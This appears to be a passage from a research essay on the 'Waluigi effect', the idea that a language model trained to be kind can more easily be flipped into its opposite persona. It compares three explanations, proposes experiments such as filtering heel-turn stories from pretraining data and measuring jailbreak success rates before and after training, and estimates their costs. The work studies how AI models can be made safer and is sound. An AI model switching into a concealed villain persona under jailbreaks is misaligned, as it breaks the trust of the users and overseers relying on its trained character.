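The three explanations of the Waluigi effect disagree about what would make the opposite character easier to bring out.

| Experiment | Expectation learned from stories | Persona selection | Compensating weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove heel turns and concealed villains from pre-training | Harder | Little change, if other villains remain | No change |
| Train on kind characters who never turn | Harder | Harder | Easier, if the output must stay close to the original |
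| Tighten the limit on change while strengthening kindness by the same amount | No particular effect | No particular effect | Easier |
| Describe a virtuous character to an untrained base model | Easier | Harder, if the description is believable | No prediction |

In the studies by Tice et al. and Kutasov et al., which are relevant to the experiment with kind characters, the models behaved better. This is some evidence against compensating weights, but neither team tried to hold the output constant, and they counted only bad choices the models made without a jailbreak. A better measure would be how often the same set of jailbreaks succeeds before and after the training. If the success rate rose from 10% to 15%, about 680 attempts on each version would usually be enough to detect the increase.

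The easiest way to separate the story explanation from persona selection is to test how the base model responds to a virtuous character, because this requires no training. Removing heel turns from the pre-training data would be more conclusive about where the expectation comes from. Tice and colleagues showed that such filtering is feasible by removing 9.3% of their pre-training documents with a list of forbidden terms. But a list of terms can find a mention of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, much more easily than a kind uncle who proves to be a thief, so a language model would have to read the stories and label the heel turns. Each of their training runs also took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, and researchers would need at least two runs, one without the heel turns and one without an equal number of other stories.
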